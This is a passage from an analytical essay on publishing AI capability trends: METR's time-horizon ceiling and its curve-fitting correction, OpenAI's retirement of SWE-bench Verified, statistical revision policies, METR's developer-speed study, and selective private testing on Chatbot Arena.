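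The interval is also narrower than the one for Opus 4.6, although Mythos Preview was closer to the ceiling. The upper end is 6.5 times the lower end for Mythos Preview and more than 12 times for Opus 4.6. A likely reason is the slope. Mythos Preview's 80% horizon was 3 hours 6 minutes, which implies a $\beta$ of about 0.84 if its 50% horizon was 16 hours. Opus 4.6 had an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes and a 50% horizon of 12 hours, which implies a $\beta$ of about 0.6. A steeper curve crosses 50% at a better-defined point, so doing well on tasks of one to four hours can narrow the interval without adding any evidence about 30-hour tasks. (If the unpublished estimate was above about 32 hours, the slope was no steeper than for Opus 4.6 and this explanation fails.)

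### How news sites and forecasters used the figure

The Decoder put the measurement problem in its headline and reported METR's warning against extrapolation. Other sites reported less of this. Blockchain.News' *Claude Mythos Preview hits 16hr eval window* gave the bound and the interval and said the model was at the upper limit of current evaluations. But it misread the figure as a sign of the model's "endurance".

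The website traeai also mentioned the limits of the task suite, but described the interval of 8.5 to 55 hours as "indicating statistical robustness". It added that the horizon of at least 16 hours was more than twice that of the next-best model. That ratio seems to come from the 80% horizon, since 16 hours is only a third more than Opus 4.6's 12. gentic.news reported the doubling and told readers to watch for Anthropic to publish the horizon in hours, although METR measured it. The site suggested GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 as possible runners-up, both long out of date.

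People who cited the number often included the warning, but they presented it as a remark about the test. Readers had to work out for themselves how it affected a particular comparison or forecast. One forum commenter took the horizon to be exactly 16 hours, assumed it would double every three months, and calculated that AI would reach 160 hours, a working month, in about ten months. Starting from the two ends of METR's interval instead gives a range of five to 13 months.

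METR's result for Mythos Preview could do little to decide between two forecasts made before it was published. Donahue (2026), in *How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?*, compared METR's time horizons for 19 models with scores that combined many other benchmarks. The two measures were closely correlated for the 14 models from the reasoning era ($R^2$ of 0.977), and the fitted line predicted 16 hours for Mythos Preview. *Over eight months of progress in two* predicted 87 hours by extrapolating from Opus 4.6. It also cited Anthropic's report that the model had completed two of three research tasks that would take an expert more than 40 hours.

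"At least 16 hours" is compatible with both forecasts. The interval favors Donahue's because the other forecast, 87 hours, is well above the interval's upper end, but that upper end depends heavily on the few longest tasks in the suite. An outsider could read METR's announcement as showing that Donahue's forecast was almost exactly right, but 16 hours was only the point at which METR had chosen to stop giving exact figures.

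By the autumn, forecasters were filling in the missing part of METR's graph by converting Epoch AI's index scores into METR horizons. Naam objects that the results are far longer than AI companies' internal figures. The conversion is also unchecked at these longer horizons, because forecasters can check it only where METR has enough tasks.

### What a lower bound does to a trend line

In this invented example, the true horizon doubles every four months, and the suite cannot measure horizons above 16 hours:

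| Month | True horizon | Published result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 hours | 2 hours |
| 4 | 4 hours | 4 hours |
| 8 | 8 hours | 8 hours |
| 12 | 16 hours | 16 hours |
| 16 | 32 hours | At least 16 hours |
| 20 | 64 hours | At least 16 hours |

If an analyst enters the last two results as exactly 16 hours, the fitted doubling time is 6.4 months instead of four. Extended by a year, to month 32, the line reaches 88 hours, but the true horizon would be 512. The flattening comes entirely from the test's ceiling, but on the graph it looks just like a slowdown in AI progress.

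Leaving out the last two models gives the right answer here because the measurements contain no errors. When measurements do contain errors, leaving out high results also introduces a bias. Suppose two models came out in month 12, both with a true horizon of 16 hours, and the evaluator measured one at 11.3 hours and the other at 22.6. A line fitted to these two and the three earlier models still gives a doubling time of four months. If the evaluator drops the second model for being above the ceiling, the estimated doubling time rises to 4.7 months, because only the measurement that was too low remains.

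Censored regression avoids both mistakes by using a bound as a bound. It chooses the line $a + bx$ and the scatter $s$ that maximize

$$L = \prod_{\text{measured}} \frac{1}{s}\,\varphi\!\left(\frac{y_i - a - b x_i}{s}\right) \times \prod_{\text{bounded}} \left[1 - \Phi\!\left(\frac{c - a - b x_j}{s}\right)\right]$$

Here $y$ is the logarithm of the horizon, $x$ is the release date and $c$ is the logarithm of the 16-hour limit. $\varphi$ and $\Phi$ are the density and the cumulative probability of the normal distribution. The first product is larger for lines that pass closer to the measured horizons. The second contains the probability, for each bounded model, that its result would be above the limit. With a typical scatter of half a doubling, that probability is 98% if the line is one doubling above the limit on the model's release date, 50% if it is at the limit, and 2% if it is one doubling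 below.

Lower bounds can rule out slow progress but can't distinguish fast progress from very fast progress, because once the trend line is well above the bounds, making it steeper barely changes how well it fits. A series that ends in several lower bounds should therefore have a wide interval on the upper side of its growth rate.

For a single model such as Mythos Preview, even the direction of the error is uncertain. Treating its result as exactly 16 hours makes the trend line too flat if the true horizon was 40 hours, but too steep if it was nine. An overestimate is plausible because most of Barry's alternative methods lowered the estimates for models near the ceiling.

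### Choosing what to publish

The evaluator can publish the estimate as usual, with its wide interval, as METR did for Opus 4.6. This gives other analysts the most information, but many readers remember only the point estimate, and some complained that the top edge of METR's graph cut off the upper end of the interval. It helps if the evaluator adds a sentence giving its own judgment. When METR published Opus 4.5's original interval, which reached above 20 hours, it said it would be surprised if the true horizon was that long, given the model's results elsewhere.

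A lower bound, such as "at least 16 hours", keeps the model on the graph and prevents false precision. Its main weakness is that if the next model also gets "at least 16 hours", the graph shows no difference between them, even if the second is far better. The bound is also useful only if the evaluator sticks to it. METR later published figures far above 16 hours for GPT-5.6 Sol under its alternative rules for handling cheating.

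Shading or labeling the unreliable region covers every later model and warns people who extend the trend line. But the warning is lost when someone copies only the number. Any fixed boundary will also be somewhat arbitrary. Opus 4.6's 12-hour result was below METR's limit, yet a METR researcher wrote in a forum comment that the suite could not accurately measure that model either.

Evaluators may also be able to report a different quantity that the test can still measure. For example, Mythos Preview's 80% horizon was in a range with many more tasks. Blockchain.News reported that this horizon matched the median prediction for the end of 2026 among superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting contests). Reporting the 80% horizon lets evaluators use a suite for longer, but the estimate depends more on the assumed curve, so they should not replace the 50% horizon with it as the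 headline figure without saying so.

When a model nearly saturates a test, an evaluator can report a range. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* did this for another test that GPT-6 Astra nearly saturated, which measured how well the model solves problems without first writing out its reasoning. The post's headline estimate put the 50% horizon between 8 minutes and an hour, and probably between 15 and 40 minutes, so anyone who wants a single number has to choose one themselves. The post also mentioned that the UK AI Security Institute had estimated 30 minutes using only mathematics.

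Withholding an estimate is safest when the tests put almost no upper limit on it. METR withheld one for Claude Mythos 5 in June but still published findings about the model. It generally did better than the early Mythos Preview on the hard tasks, and METR thought it was probably a roughly on-trend advance that could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. Readers learn more from these findings than from another estimate of "at least 16 hours". However, METR based its "roughly on-trend" judgment partly on evidence from Anthropic and on expectations from earlier models, so the judgment cannot serve as a new data point for the trend.

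Finally, the evaluator can close the series and start another. Adding long tasks to the old series is slow. According to a METR researcher, even the incomplete set of human times for HCAST and RE-Bench took several researcher-years to collect. METR also built a set of long programming tasks, MirrorCode, with Epoch AI, but models had partly saturated it before it was finished. The same researcher expected that maintaining the time horizon in its original form would eventually stop being worth the effort.

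The evaluator should probably draw the first model above the ceiling as an upward arrow, include "at least" in its label, and mark the value as a bound in a column of the data file. The data file should also include the full interval. Once a second frontier model passes the ceiling, the series can no longer show progress at the frontier, so the evaluator should end the trend line at the last model it could measure. Later models can still appear as arrows, and the evaluator can compare them in words.

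### The withdrawal of SWE-bench Verified

A percentage score cannot exceed 100%, but the highest achievable score can be lower if some of the questions are broken. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) presented 500 real programming problems, selected from 1,699 in an earlier benchmark after three experts reviewed each one. A model gets a problem description and the project's code, and its fix must pass tests it cannot see. The benchmark became a standard measure of programming ability, and METR used it in 2025 to check its time-horizon trend.

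OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) announced that the company had stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and advised other developers to do the same. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models. It had at least six experienced engineers review each of the 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently over 64 attempts.

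They found serious flaws in 59.4% of these problems. In 35.5%, the tests required details that a correct solution did not need, such as a particular function name that the description never mentioned. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description had left out, and 5.1% had other faults.

The 59.4% applies only to the problems OpenAI audited, which it chose because a model often failed them. That share comes to about 82 problems, or 16.4% of the benchmark's 500. If no model could solve any of these legitimately, the highest legitimate score would be 83.6%, less than three points above the record. They would then account for a third of a model's failures at a score of 50% but 86% at a score of 80.9%, so a score that high would show very little about what the model still can't do.

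OpenAI's other reason was that models had seen the answers. The problems come from public code that developers train models on. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns per problem. Each model could reproduce the original human fix or exact details of the description for some problems. Google's model, Gemini 3 Flash, did so for one problem when given only the problem's identification number.

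GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, its written reasoning included, from memory, a setting that the hidden tests required but the description did not mention. The 31 problems are worth 6.2 percentage points, about as much as the record rose in the previous six months. OpenAI did not show that leaked answers caused that increase, but leaked answers could cause one of the same size.

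Flawed tests lower scores on SWE-bench Verified, and leaked answers raise them. Running more attempts doesn't reduce either effect, and wider confidence intervals would not have fixed the problem. TH1.1, by contrast, could still measure weaker models after the best ones had reached its ceiling. Ending the SWE-bench Verified series was therefore the right decision, even though OpenAI has an interest in how people compare its models with others.

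OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro until better tests were available. Its checks found leaked material there too, but less often, and no model reproduced a complete fix word for word. An evaluator that switches to SWE-bench Pro should start a new line, because the problems are different and 80% on one test doesn't correspond to a fixed score on the other. If it keeps the old line on display, it should mark the line as ending in February 2026 and warn that the later part of the rise may partly reflect leaked answers, since models may have learned some of them long before OpenAI looked for them.

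## Correcting mistakes, recording changes and deciding when an update is due

When OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified, it retired a series. An evaluator can also change a published trend by adding a result, correcting a mistake or restating the headline rate. Each of the four changes requires something different from people who have used the old figures:

| Change | Example from METR | What users of the old figures should do |
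|---|---|---|
| Adding a result | Gemini 3.1 Pro, April 2026 | Keep the older figures |
| Correcting a mistake | The curve-fitting error, March 2026 | Replace every affected figure |
| Restating the headline rate | 165 days to 131 days, January 2026 | Redo forecasts that used the rate |
| Retiring a series | TH1, which ends with models from November 2025 | Stop extending the old line |

One new result rarely justifies changing the headline rate. Suppose a series has 15 models spread evenly over three years and a doubling time of 131 days. If the next model's result is twice what the trend line predicts, the doubling time falls only to about 126 days. A correction can matter more because it may change many points at once.

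### The regularization mistake

On February 20, 2026, METR added Claude Opus 4.6 to its graph with a 50% horizon of about 14.5 hours. Eleven days later, it lowered the figure to 12 hours without retesting the model, because it had found a mistake in the program that fits the success curves.

Such a program normally looks for the horizon $h$ and slope $\beta$ that make the model's observed successes and failures most likely. METR's program also subtracted a penalty for steep slopes. In simplified form, it maximized

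$$C\,\ell(h,\beta) - \beta^2$$

where $\ell$ is the log-likelihood, which measures how well the curve matches the results, and $C$ sets how much the results count compared with the penalty. METR had set $C$ to 10. Statisticians call this kind of penalty regularization and often use it to keep a fit from following noise. At the maximum,

$$C\,\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial \beta} = 2\beta$$

so the program stopped at a slope where a steeper curve would still have matched the results better.

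The penalty did not apply to $h$ directly, but flattening the curve moved the horizon anyway. The curve still had to predict about the right total number of successes, so it rotated around a pivot, a task length in the range where the model succeeds on some tasks and fails on others. If the pivot is at $m$ and the slope changes from $\beta$ to $\beta'$, the horizon becomes approximately

$$h' = m\left(\frac{h}{m}\right)^{\beta/\beta'}$$

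Suppose a strong model has a true horizon of 12 hours and a pivot of 2 hours. A slope that is 10% too shallow raises its estimated horizon to 14.6 hours, about the size of the error for Opus 4.6. A weak model's horizon is below its pivot, so the same error lowers the estimate. If its true horizon is 4 minutes and its pivot is 12 minutes, the estimate falls to about 3.5 minutes.

Barry's technical note for METR reports that the penalty tended to shorten the 50% horizons of weak models and lengthen those of strong models, with less effect on models in between. The penalty also generally shortened the 80% horizons of all models. METR fixed this by raising $C$ to 100,000, which left the penalty in the program but made it 10,000 times weaker. The fix lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%.

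The new figure for Opus 4.6 was well inside the old confidence interval of about six to 98 hours, but the correction was still necessary. The interval reflects chance in which tasks METR used, whereas the penalty pushed the strongest models' horizons in the same direction. An evaluator that corrected only errors that moved a figure outside its confidence interval would not have fixed this one.

The penalty also made the trend line slightly too steep, because it moved weak and strong models in opposite directions. In its January post, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 5 hours 20 minutes. Metavert reports that the later data file gives about 4.9 hours on the same suite, and the March correction is the only logged change that could explain the difference. Using the lower figure lengthens the doubling time between the first GPT-4 and Opus 4.5 from 151 days to 154. The true effect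 is probably a little larger, since the penalty may also have lowered GPT-4's horizon.

METR kept the correction separate from a possible improvement in method. Barry reasoned that pulling slopes toward zero had no good justification, but that pulling them toward the average slope could make sense. Pulling them all the way to the average gives every model the same slope, and the curve with a single slope had done best in Barry's comparison. If METR had adopted that curve on March 3, the published horizon would have fallen from 14.5 hours to about eight, and readers might have blamed the whole drop on the mistake. METR made only the correction, so readers could see how much the mistake had mattered.

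### How METR disclosed it and which copies changed

METR's web page for the graph has a dated list of updates. The March 3 entry reads, in full, "Corrected a regularization mistake that affected our measurements." METR's *Progress Report* (2026) also mentions the correction of a modeling error and links to a post about it on X. Later in March, Barry's note gave the formula and compared the old and new horizons of all the models.

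Overall, METR disclosed the error well. It acted quickly, called the error a mistake and explained it in enough detail for a statistician to reproduce it. The one-line entry was much less useful by itself, because it doesn't give the size or direction of the change or name any models. Someone who had used the 14.5-hour figure in a forecast would have had to look elsewhere to learn whether the correction mattered.

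On March 5, two days after the fix, Cotra used the corrected figure of 12 hours and the new interval, though Cotra works at METR and was well placed to hear about it. The news site Aigazine still gave 14.5 hours and the old interval in a copy from late May. Epoch AI writes on its page about the measure that it takes the horizons directly from METR's analysis, but the page's text has no version number or retrieval date, so a reader can't tell from it whether the figures include the correction.

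On February 25, between the first figure and the correction, Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026) reported that the latest results had turned the mood around the graph "from feverish to panicked". The corrected figure would have supported much the same story, since 12 hours was still more than twice the horizon of Opus 4.5. Although the article covered the latest results, it still gave METR's original doubling time of roughly seven months, four weeks after METR had published the faster recent rate.

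Mixing corrected and uncorrected figures can create errors that are in neither set. Opus 4.6 had 2.7 times the horizon of Opus 4.5 in the old figures and has 2.4 times in the corrected ones. Someone who takes the Opus 4.5 figure from the January post and the Opus 4.6 figure from the current page gets 2.2, which is too low even though both numbers come from METR.

Correcting a graph on a web page doesn't correct the screenshots people have already shared. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes researchers, engineers and businesspeople repeatedly reposting images of the graph on X. An evaluator can't recall those images, but it can print the version and date inside the plotting area, where people are less likely to crop them out.

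### What a usable record contains

A record of changes should let someone who copied a figure months ago find out whether it is still good, and by how much it has moved if not. For METR's correction, a fuller entry could have read:

> **March 3, 2026. Correction (TH1.1).** We mistakenly penalized steep slopes when fitting our curves. Removing the penalty lowers the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 from about 14.5 hours to 12, and the horizons of other recent models by up to 20%. We have linked the previous data file, a table of all changes and the recalculated doubling times here.

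The entry labels the change as a correction, so readers know the old number was wrong, not just measured differently. It also covers the growth rate, because many people use only that rate and may not realize that a change to individual models' numbers affects them.

The previous data file is as important as the explanation. Without it, someone checking an old forecast can't tell whether the forecaster made a mistake or correctly used a figure that METR later changed. A data file should have columns for the suite, fitting code version and estimate date. These columns would have made it easy to notice the mixture of old and new horizons.

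Public data let outsiders check the evaluator's method. Nguyen and Fithian reproduced METR's graph from its public data before testing their own curves. ErnestScribbler published the code for a separate reanalysis and notes that AI wrote practically all of it. As AI makes such checks easier, evaluators benefit more from releasing their data.

A release can still leave out the data needed for an important check. In *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, Moss treated the human time for each task as exact because some of the raw data on those times were unavailable, and warned that the resulting intervals were too narrow. ErnestScribbler likewise lacked data on the skill of the people who did each task. Without revealing its private tasks, an evaluator could publish a record of every human attempt, with an anonymous identifier for the person, their years of experience,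 and whether they succeeded.

Most people who download open code want to draw the graph or add a model, so mistakes may still go unnoticed. An evaluator could ask an outside statistician to refit the curves with different software before each new version. Two programs that are supposed to maximize the same likelihood should agree almost exactly, so this test could have caught METR's penalty without anyone knowing a model's true horizon.

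Moss also starts the title with "(Updated)", which is good practice because readers who remember the earlier analysis can see that something has changed. The label is most useful with a dated explanation of what the author changed and why.

### How four evaluators keep records

| Evaluator | Evidence of good practice | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Lists dated updates, keeps TH1 and TH1.1 available, and links to data and code | The list leaves out the largest restatement |
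| Epoch AI | Published an erratum explaining how an improved fit moved its breakpoint by one day | Old index scores change with each refit and are hard to reproduce |
| Artificial Analysis | Numbers its index versions and lists the benchmarks it added or removed | An outsider had to find old rankings in the Internet Archive |
| UK AI Security Institute | Published its trends as a dated report that readers can cite | A report does not by itself tell readers about later changes to its figures |

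METR's record is the most complete of the four for a trend line. Its update list had 17 entries by September 2026, going back to March 2025. Fifteen mainly announced new models, one announced the web page, and one was the March correction. None mentioned the introduction of TH1.1 on January 29, although that changed the headline rate.

Readers could still learn about TH1.1 from the same page, because the current version's label links to the announcement, where METR also explained that it had updated its public data. But someone reading only the list would think METR had changed nothing in January. A complete list should include changes of method even when the evaluator describes them at length elsewhere.

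Artificial Analysis uses version numbers, which make a change of method obvious. Epoch AI's erratum is more informative than METR's one-line entry because it gives the size of the effect. Epoch AI would also need to publish the old and new scores side by side for the index itself, because every score in it can change at once.

The UK AI Security Institute has less freedom to publish its tests because some concern dangerous capabilities. It could still keep a public list of changes to its scores and fitted rates. Its open-source testing software, Inspect, already lets outsiders check how a test runs even when they can't see the questions.

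### Revision policies in official statistics

National statistics offices have dealt with similar problems for much longer. They publish early estimates of economic growth because governments and businesses can't wait for complete data, then revise them as more data arrive. In a regular annual revision in September 2023, the UK's Office for National Statistics (ONS) changed its estimate of the economy's size at the end of 2021 from 1.2% below its pre-pandemic level to 0.6% above, reversing a much-discussed finding.

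The 2018 edition of the UK's Code of Practice for Statistics distinguishes scheduled revisions from unscheduled corrections of errors. Under the code, producers should release both as soon as practicable, follow a published policy, and explain the scale, cause and impact. Eurostat's 2013 guidelines for the main European economic indicators distinguish between routine revisions, which add late data, major revisions, which follow changes in methods or sources, and unscheduled revisions, which include corrections of mistakes. The guidelines also recommend announcing major revisions in advance and keeping earlier releases, which statisticians call vintages.

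Keeping vintages makes it possible to measure how reliable first estimates are. For AI models, the natural unit is the doubling, and the average revision is

$$\bar R = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log_2\frac{\text{latest horizon}_i}{\text{first horizon}_i}$$

If this average stays below zero over several independent revisions, the evaluator's first estimates tend to be too high. METR's published figures already allow a small table of vintages:

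| Model | December 2025 (TH1) | First figure on TH1.1 | TH1.1 after the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 5 h 20 min | about 4.9 h |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Not yet released | about 14.5 h | 11 h 59 min |

The correction lowered the estimate for Opus 4.5 by about 0.12 doublings and the estimate for Opus 4.6 by about 0.28. Both changes have the same cause, so they are one piece of evidence about METR's methods, which is not enough to infer a general bias. With a few more years of saved versions of its estimates, an evaluator could measure any such bias properly and warn readers how far first estimates usually move.

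Evaluators could adopt the announcements, the labels and the vintages almost unchanged. A fixed schedule would suit them less well. Statistics offices know roughly when late survey returns will come in, and they can legally require many businesses to answer. An AI evaluator doesn't know when developers will release their next models, may need their permission to test early versions, and can't test a model that its developer has withdrawn.

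The size of the economy in a past quarter is fixed under a given definition, so each revision should bring the estimate closer to it. METR's change of suite, however, slightly changed what the horizon measured, so it is more like a change of definition than a revision based on late data. This makes it especially important to keep the old TH1 series available.

Figures that trigger contracts or policies also need a rule for whether to correct published values. In June 2025, the ONS announced that incorrect data on vehicle tax had raised its published inflation rate for April by 0.1 percentage points, to 3.5%. It left the official figure unchanged, in line with its revisions policy, and used correct data from the next month on. Many payments depend on inflation figures, so leaving a small known error in place can be less disruptive than repeatedly revising them.

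AI trend lines now have a similar use, since Anthropic's safety policy compares the current rate of progress with an earlier one. A policy like this should specify whether it uses the first published rate or the latest revision. The latest rate is usually the better choice for safety, because a developer shouldn't avoid a safeguard by relying on a known mistake. But if a revision lowers the rate after the safeguard has taken effect, there should be a review before anyone removes it, since the next revision could raise the rate again.

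### The case for a duty to update

An evaluator that publishes a trend line arguably has some duty to update it, because many people use it to plan, though publishing it doesn't promise that it will be maintained forever. Nguyen and Fithian note that the *New York Times* called METR "the world's informal A.I. umpire" and compared its graph to Moore's law, the long-running trend in computer chips. They also write that the graph helped prompt advocacy for slowing AI development, including by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the US senator Bernie Sanders.

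The evaluator is also the first to learn that a figure is out of date. METR's staff knew about the fitting mistake before readers did, and they could see which tasks the newest models were solving before outsiders could. If an evaluator keeps quiet, readers will continue to rely on its graph for decisions where its own staff no longer would.

Delaying an update can cause a larger error than making a mistake in the calculations. The correction to the Opus 4.6 estimate equaled about 36 days of progress at a doubling time of 131 days. METR's page showed no new update for the 151 days from May 8 to October 6. If the trend continued at the same rate, the frontier would have risen to 2.2 times its starting level over that period. However, readers can tell from a graph's date that it is old, but they had no easy way to see the penalty in the fitting program.

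### The case against a strict duty

Measurement noise is the most common reason not to revise a trend after each new result. METR (2026) wrote of the wide interval for Opus 4.5, "we mean those error bars", in its January note on the limits of the measure. If an evaluator announced a new rate whenever a model landed above or below the line, the apparent change would often be due to chance. Noise is a good reason to wait before restating a rate, but not to delay correcting a known mistake.

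Updating a graph also takes time. Testing 15 notable models a year one after another would take at least 15 to 30 weeks at the pace METR gives for its evaluations, not counting any work on longer tasks. A strict duty to keep the old graph current could therefore delay the better test that would replace it. It could also discourage a small organization from publishing a graph at all.

Frequent updates can also make results harder to compare. If an evaluator improves its method every month and recalculates scores only for the models it can still run, the series soon mixes results from many different methods. This is more likely when access to models is limited, and an evaluator might then do better to keep a stable version for a year than to make a series of partial repairs.

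These objections are strong against a duty to remeasure but weak against a duty to warn readers. METR can add a sentence to its page in minutes, without testing anything. It did this when it listed recent models that lacked estimates and when it posted a notice about horizons above 16 hours. Its publication policy is a limited duty of the same kind, because it covers only results that METR already has.

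The four kinds of change therefore need different timetables. An evaluator should correct a mistake as soon as it has confirmed the new figures, and post a warning first if that will take more than a few days. It can add results as they become ready. It should restate the headline rate on dates announced in advance, perhaps twice a year, so that it can't delay a restatement until the number is striking. A change of suite or a correction that affects the rate would justify an extra restatement. It should retire a series once the test can no longer measure progress at the frontier, even if the replacement isn't ready.

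Evaluators should show the date a graph was last reviewed separately from the date it was last changed. If the label is "Last changed May 8, last reviewed October 1", readers can see that the evaluator checked the graph in October and decided to leave it alone. With only the date of the last change, they can't tell whether the evaluator chose not to update the graph or neglected it.

### A test case from METR's productivity study

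METR faced a harder version of this problem with its study of how AI affects software developers. Many people used the result to judge whether rising benchmark scores led to faster work, even though the study did not produce a trend line. In the first half of 2025, 16 experienced developers worked on 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well. For each task, METR randomly decided whether they could use AI. They took 19% longer when AI was allowed, although they believed afterward that it had made them about 20% faster.

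The 2025 finding applied to particular people, projects and tools, and the tools soon changed. METR ran a follow-up with newer AI and reported it in February 2026. Ten developers from the original study took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. For newly recruited developers, the estimate was 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, so someone who applied the noise argument strictly might not have added any comment to the 2025 finding.

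METR nevertheless reported that newer models seemed to speed developers up meaningfully, and judged that the true effect was probably larger than it appeared in the raw data. Some developers had declined to take part, or had kept certain work out of the study, because they expected AI to speed up that work and did not want to risk doing it without AI.

Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take two hours without AI, and AI would halve the time for four of them and not change the other six. AI would cut the total from 20 hours to 16, a saving of 20%. If the developer keeps those four tasks out of the study, the study would find no saving. Recruiting more developers who did the same would narrow the interval around that estimate without correcting it.

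Many developers had also begun to use several AI agents at once. If a developer supervises three agents for the same two hours and records two hours for each task, the study counts six hours of work instead of two. Dividing the two hours among the tasks would fix the total, but it requires a record of how the developer's attention shifted between them. METR concluded that its method had become unreliable and began to redesign the study.

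METR fulfilled its duty to warn readers about its "19% slower" result without claiming to have a reliable replacement. It told them the likely direction of the change and why it couldn't measure the size well. A strict duty to update would have required METR to replace the figure with one it had good reason to think was biased. Saying nothing would have been worse, because people would have continued to apply a result from early 2025 to much newer tools.

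The follow-up did not correct the original finding, because better tools in 2026 do not make a 2025 measurement wrong. The old figure should stay in the record, and anyone who quotes it should state the period it covers. *METR's Time Horizon Metric Reveals AI's Exponential Task Gains*, a short online summary, does this by attributing the 19% slowdown to "early-2025 models".

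## Checking a graph for selective presentation

An evaluator can keep its graph current and correct every mistake, yet still give readers a false impression by leaving things out. It may have picked results for the impression they give, or left out something readers needed without meaning to mislead them, or nobody may have been able to measure what is missing. Readers can rarely prove intent, so it is more useful to find out which results the evaluator had, which it showed, and how it explained the difference.

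### Missing models

A quick check is to list the year's notable releases and mark the ones absent from the graph. A gap matters less if the publisher chooses models by a rule that does not depend on their scores. METR's graph had large gaps in 2026, for example, but METR listed several of the missing models and explained that testing takes weeks of staff time, which limited what it could measure.

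A gap is more worrying if somebody saw the score before deciding whether to publish it. Comparing lists will not reveal such a gap if the public doesn't know the model exists. The best-documented case comes from Chatbot Arena (now called Arena), where visitors vote for the better of two anonymous answers.

### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

Arena lets developers test unreleased models under anonymous labels. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) investigated which developers did this and what they gained. The researchers combined records of about 2 million votes, covering 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. To find the unreleased models, they also collected about 5,800 random match-ups from the site in early 2025 and used the models' answers about their own identity to infer who had made them.

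*The Leaderboard Illusion* found 27 private variants from Meta, which was about to release its Llama 4 models, and ten from Google. Another 16 Meta variants were on Arena's separate leaderboard for images, bringing Meta's total to 43. The researchers found no private models from academic labs. A developer could see how each variant scored, release the best one, and leave the other scores unpublished. The paper's conference abstract describes one provider that tested 27 variants and then made one model public, which ranked second.

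The Llama 4 model in second place also differed from the one people could download. According to dig.watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*, Meta had tuned the ranked version to appeal to voters, and the official release lacked its expressive, emoji-filled style. Meta had openly labeled the ranked version "experimental", but many users assumed the score was for the public model.

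Private testing also gives developers data. A company can keep the requests that its models receive and learn what Arena's visitors ask. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together had received 29.7%. Part of the difference came from how often Arena showed each model. On their busiest days, individual models from Google and OpenAI appeared in up to 34% of match-ups, compared with 3.3% for the startup Reka.

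To see whether such data help, the researchers trained three versions of a small model that differed only in how much of the training data came from Arena. They tested them on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult requests from Arena's visitors, with another AI model as the judge:

| Share of training data from Arena | Win rate against Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU, a general knowledge test |
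|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled while general knowledge did not improve. A trend line through Arena's top ratings could therefore rise partly because developers were learning what Arena's visitors like.

Readers should check the critics' interests too. Eight of the paper's 13 authors worked at Cohere or its research lab, and Cohere's models compete on the leaderboard. The paper discloses these ties and that the study grew out of Cohere's complaint that Arena was showing one of Cohere's models too rarely.

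### How much luck adds to the best score

Suppose a developer tests ten equally good variants and each measured rating has a standard error of 10 points. If the developer publishes only the highest rating, it will be about 15 points too high on average.

For $N$ equally good variants, the average excess is the standard error multiplied by

$$m_N = N\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} x\,\varphi(x)\,\Phi(x)^{N-1}\,dx$$

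Here $\varphi(x)$ is the normal density for a variant whose error is $x$ standard errors, and $\Phi(x)^{N-1}$ is the chance that all the others score lower. The factor $N$ appears because any of the variants could score highest. For ten variants, $m_N$ is 1.54.

| Equally good variants tested | Average excess in the best rating |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points |
| 2 | 6 points |
| 3 | 8 points |
| 10 | 15 points |
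| 27 | 20 points |
| 50 | 22 points |

Most of the gain comes from the first few variants. The standard error matters more, and it shrinks as the number of votes grows. Against equally strong opponents whose ratings are already well known, it is roughly $347/\sqrt{\text{votes}}$ points, so 1,200 votes give a standard error of 10 points and 3,000 votes give 6.3.

A 15-point lead can change a ranking, even though the higher-rated model would win only 52% of the votes between the two. Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

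Variants are rarely equally good in practice, so part of the gain from choosing the highest-rated one is real. If the true ratings of the ten variants had a standard deviation of 20 points and the standard error were still 10, the best measured rating would be about 34 points above the variants' average, and about 7 of those points would be luck.

On a trend line, a change in the number of variants can look like progress. If developers went from one variant to ten within a year, that year's gain would appear about 15 points larger than it was.

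### The operators' reply and the new rules

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* puts the gain from private testing at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes. The formula above gives about 14 points for that case, so the two sides agree on how the bias arises but disagree about its size. LMArena also objected to a simulation in which the researchers had chosen how much the variants' scores varied. The objection was fair, because *The Leaderboard Illusion* gives the simulated gain as about 100 points for ten variants in one place and about 50 points for 20 variants in another, which would require very different spreads.

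LMArena also disputed the findings about data. It put the share of open models at 40.9%, not the 8.8% it attributed to the paper. Most of the gap comes from a difference in definition. The 8.8% covers only fully open-source models, and adding open-weight models brings the researchers' own figure to 38.6%. LMArena's objection to the training experiment was stronger, because the experiment measured performance on a fixed test with an AI judge and so could not show how much real Arena ratings had risen.

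The two sides also disagreed about whether the policy had been secret. LMSYS (2024), the group that then ran the site, had published rules for testing unreleased models in March 2024. But LMArena promised in its reply that future rules would explicitly allow developers to test several variants, so the old rules had apparently left this unclear. LMArena also said that the option was open to everyone and that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in 2025.

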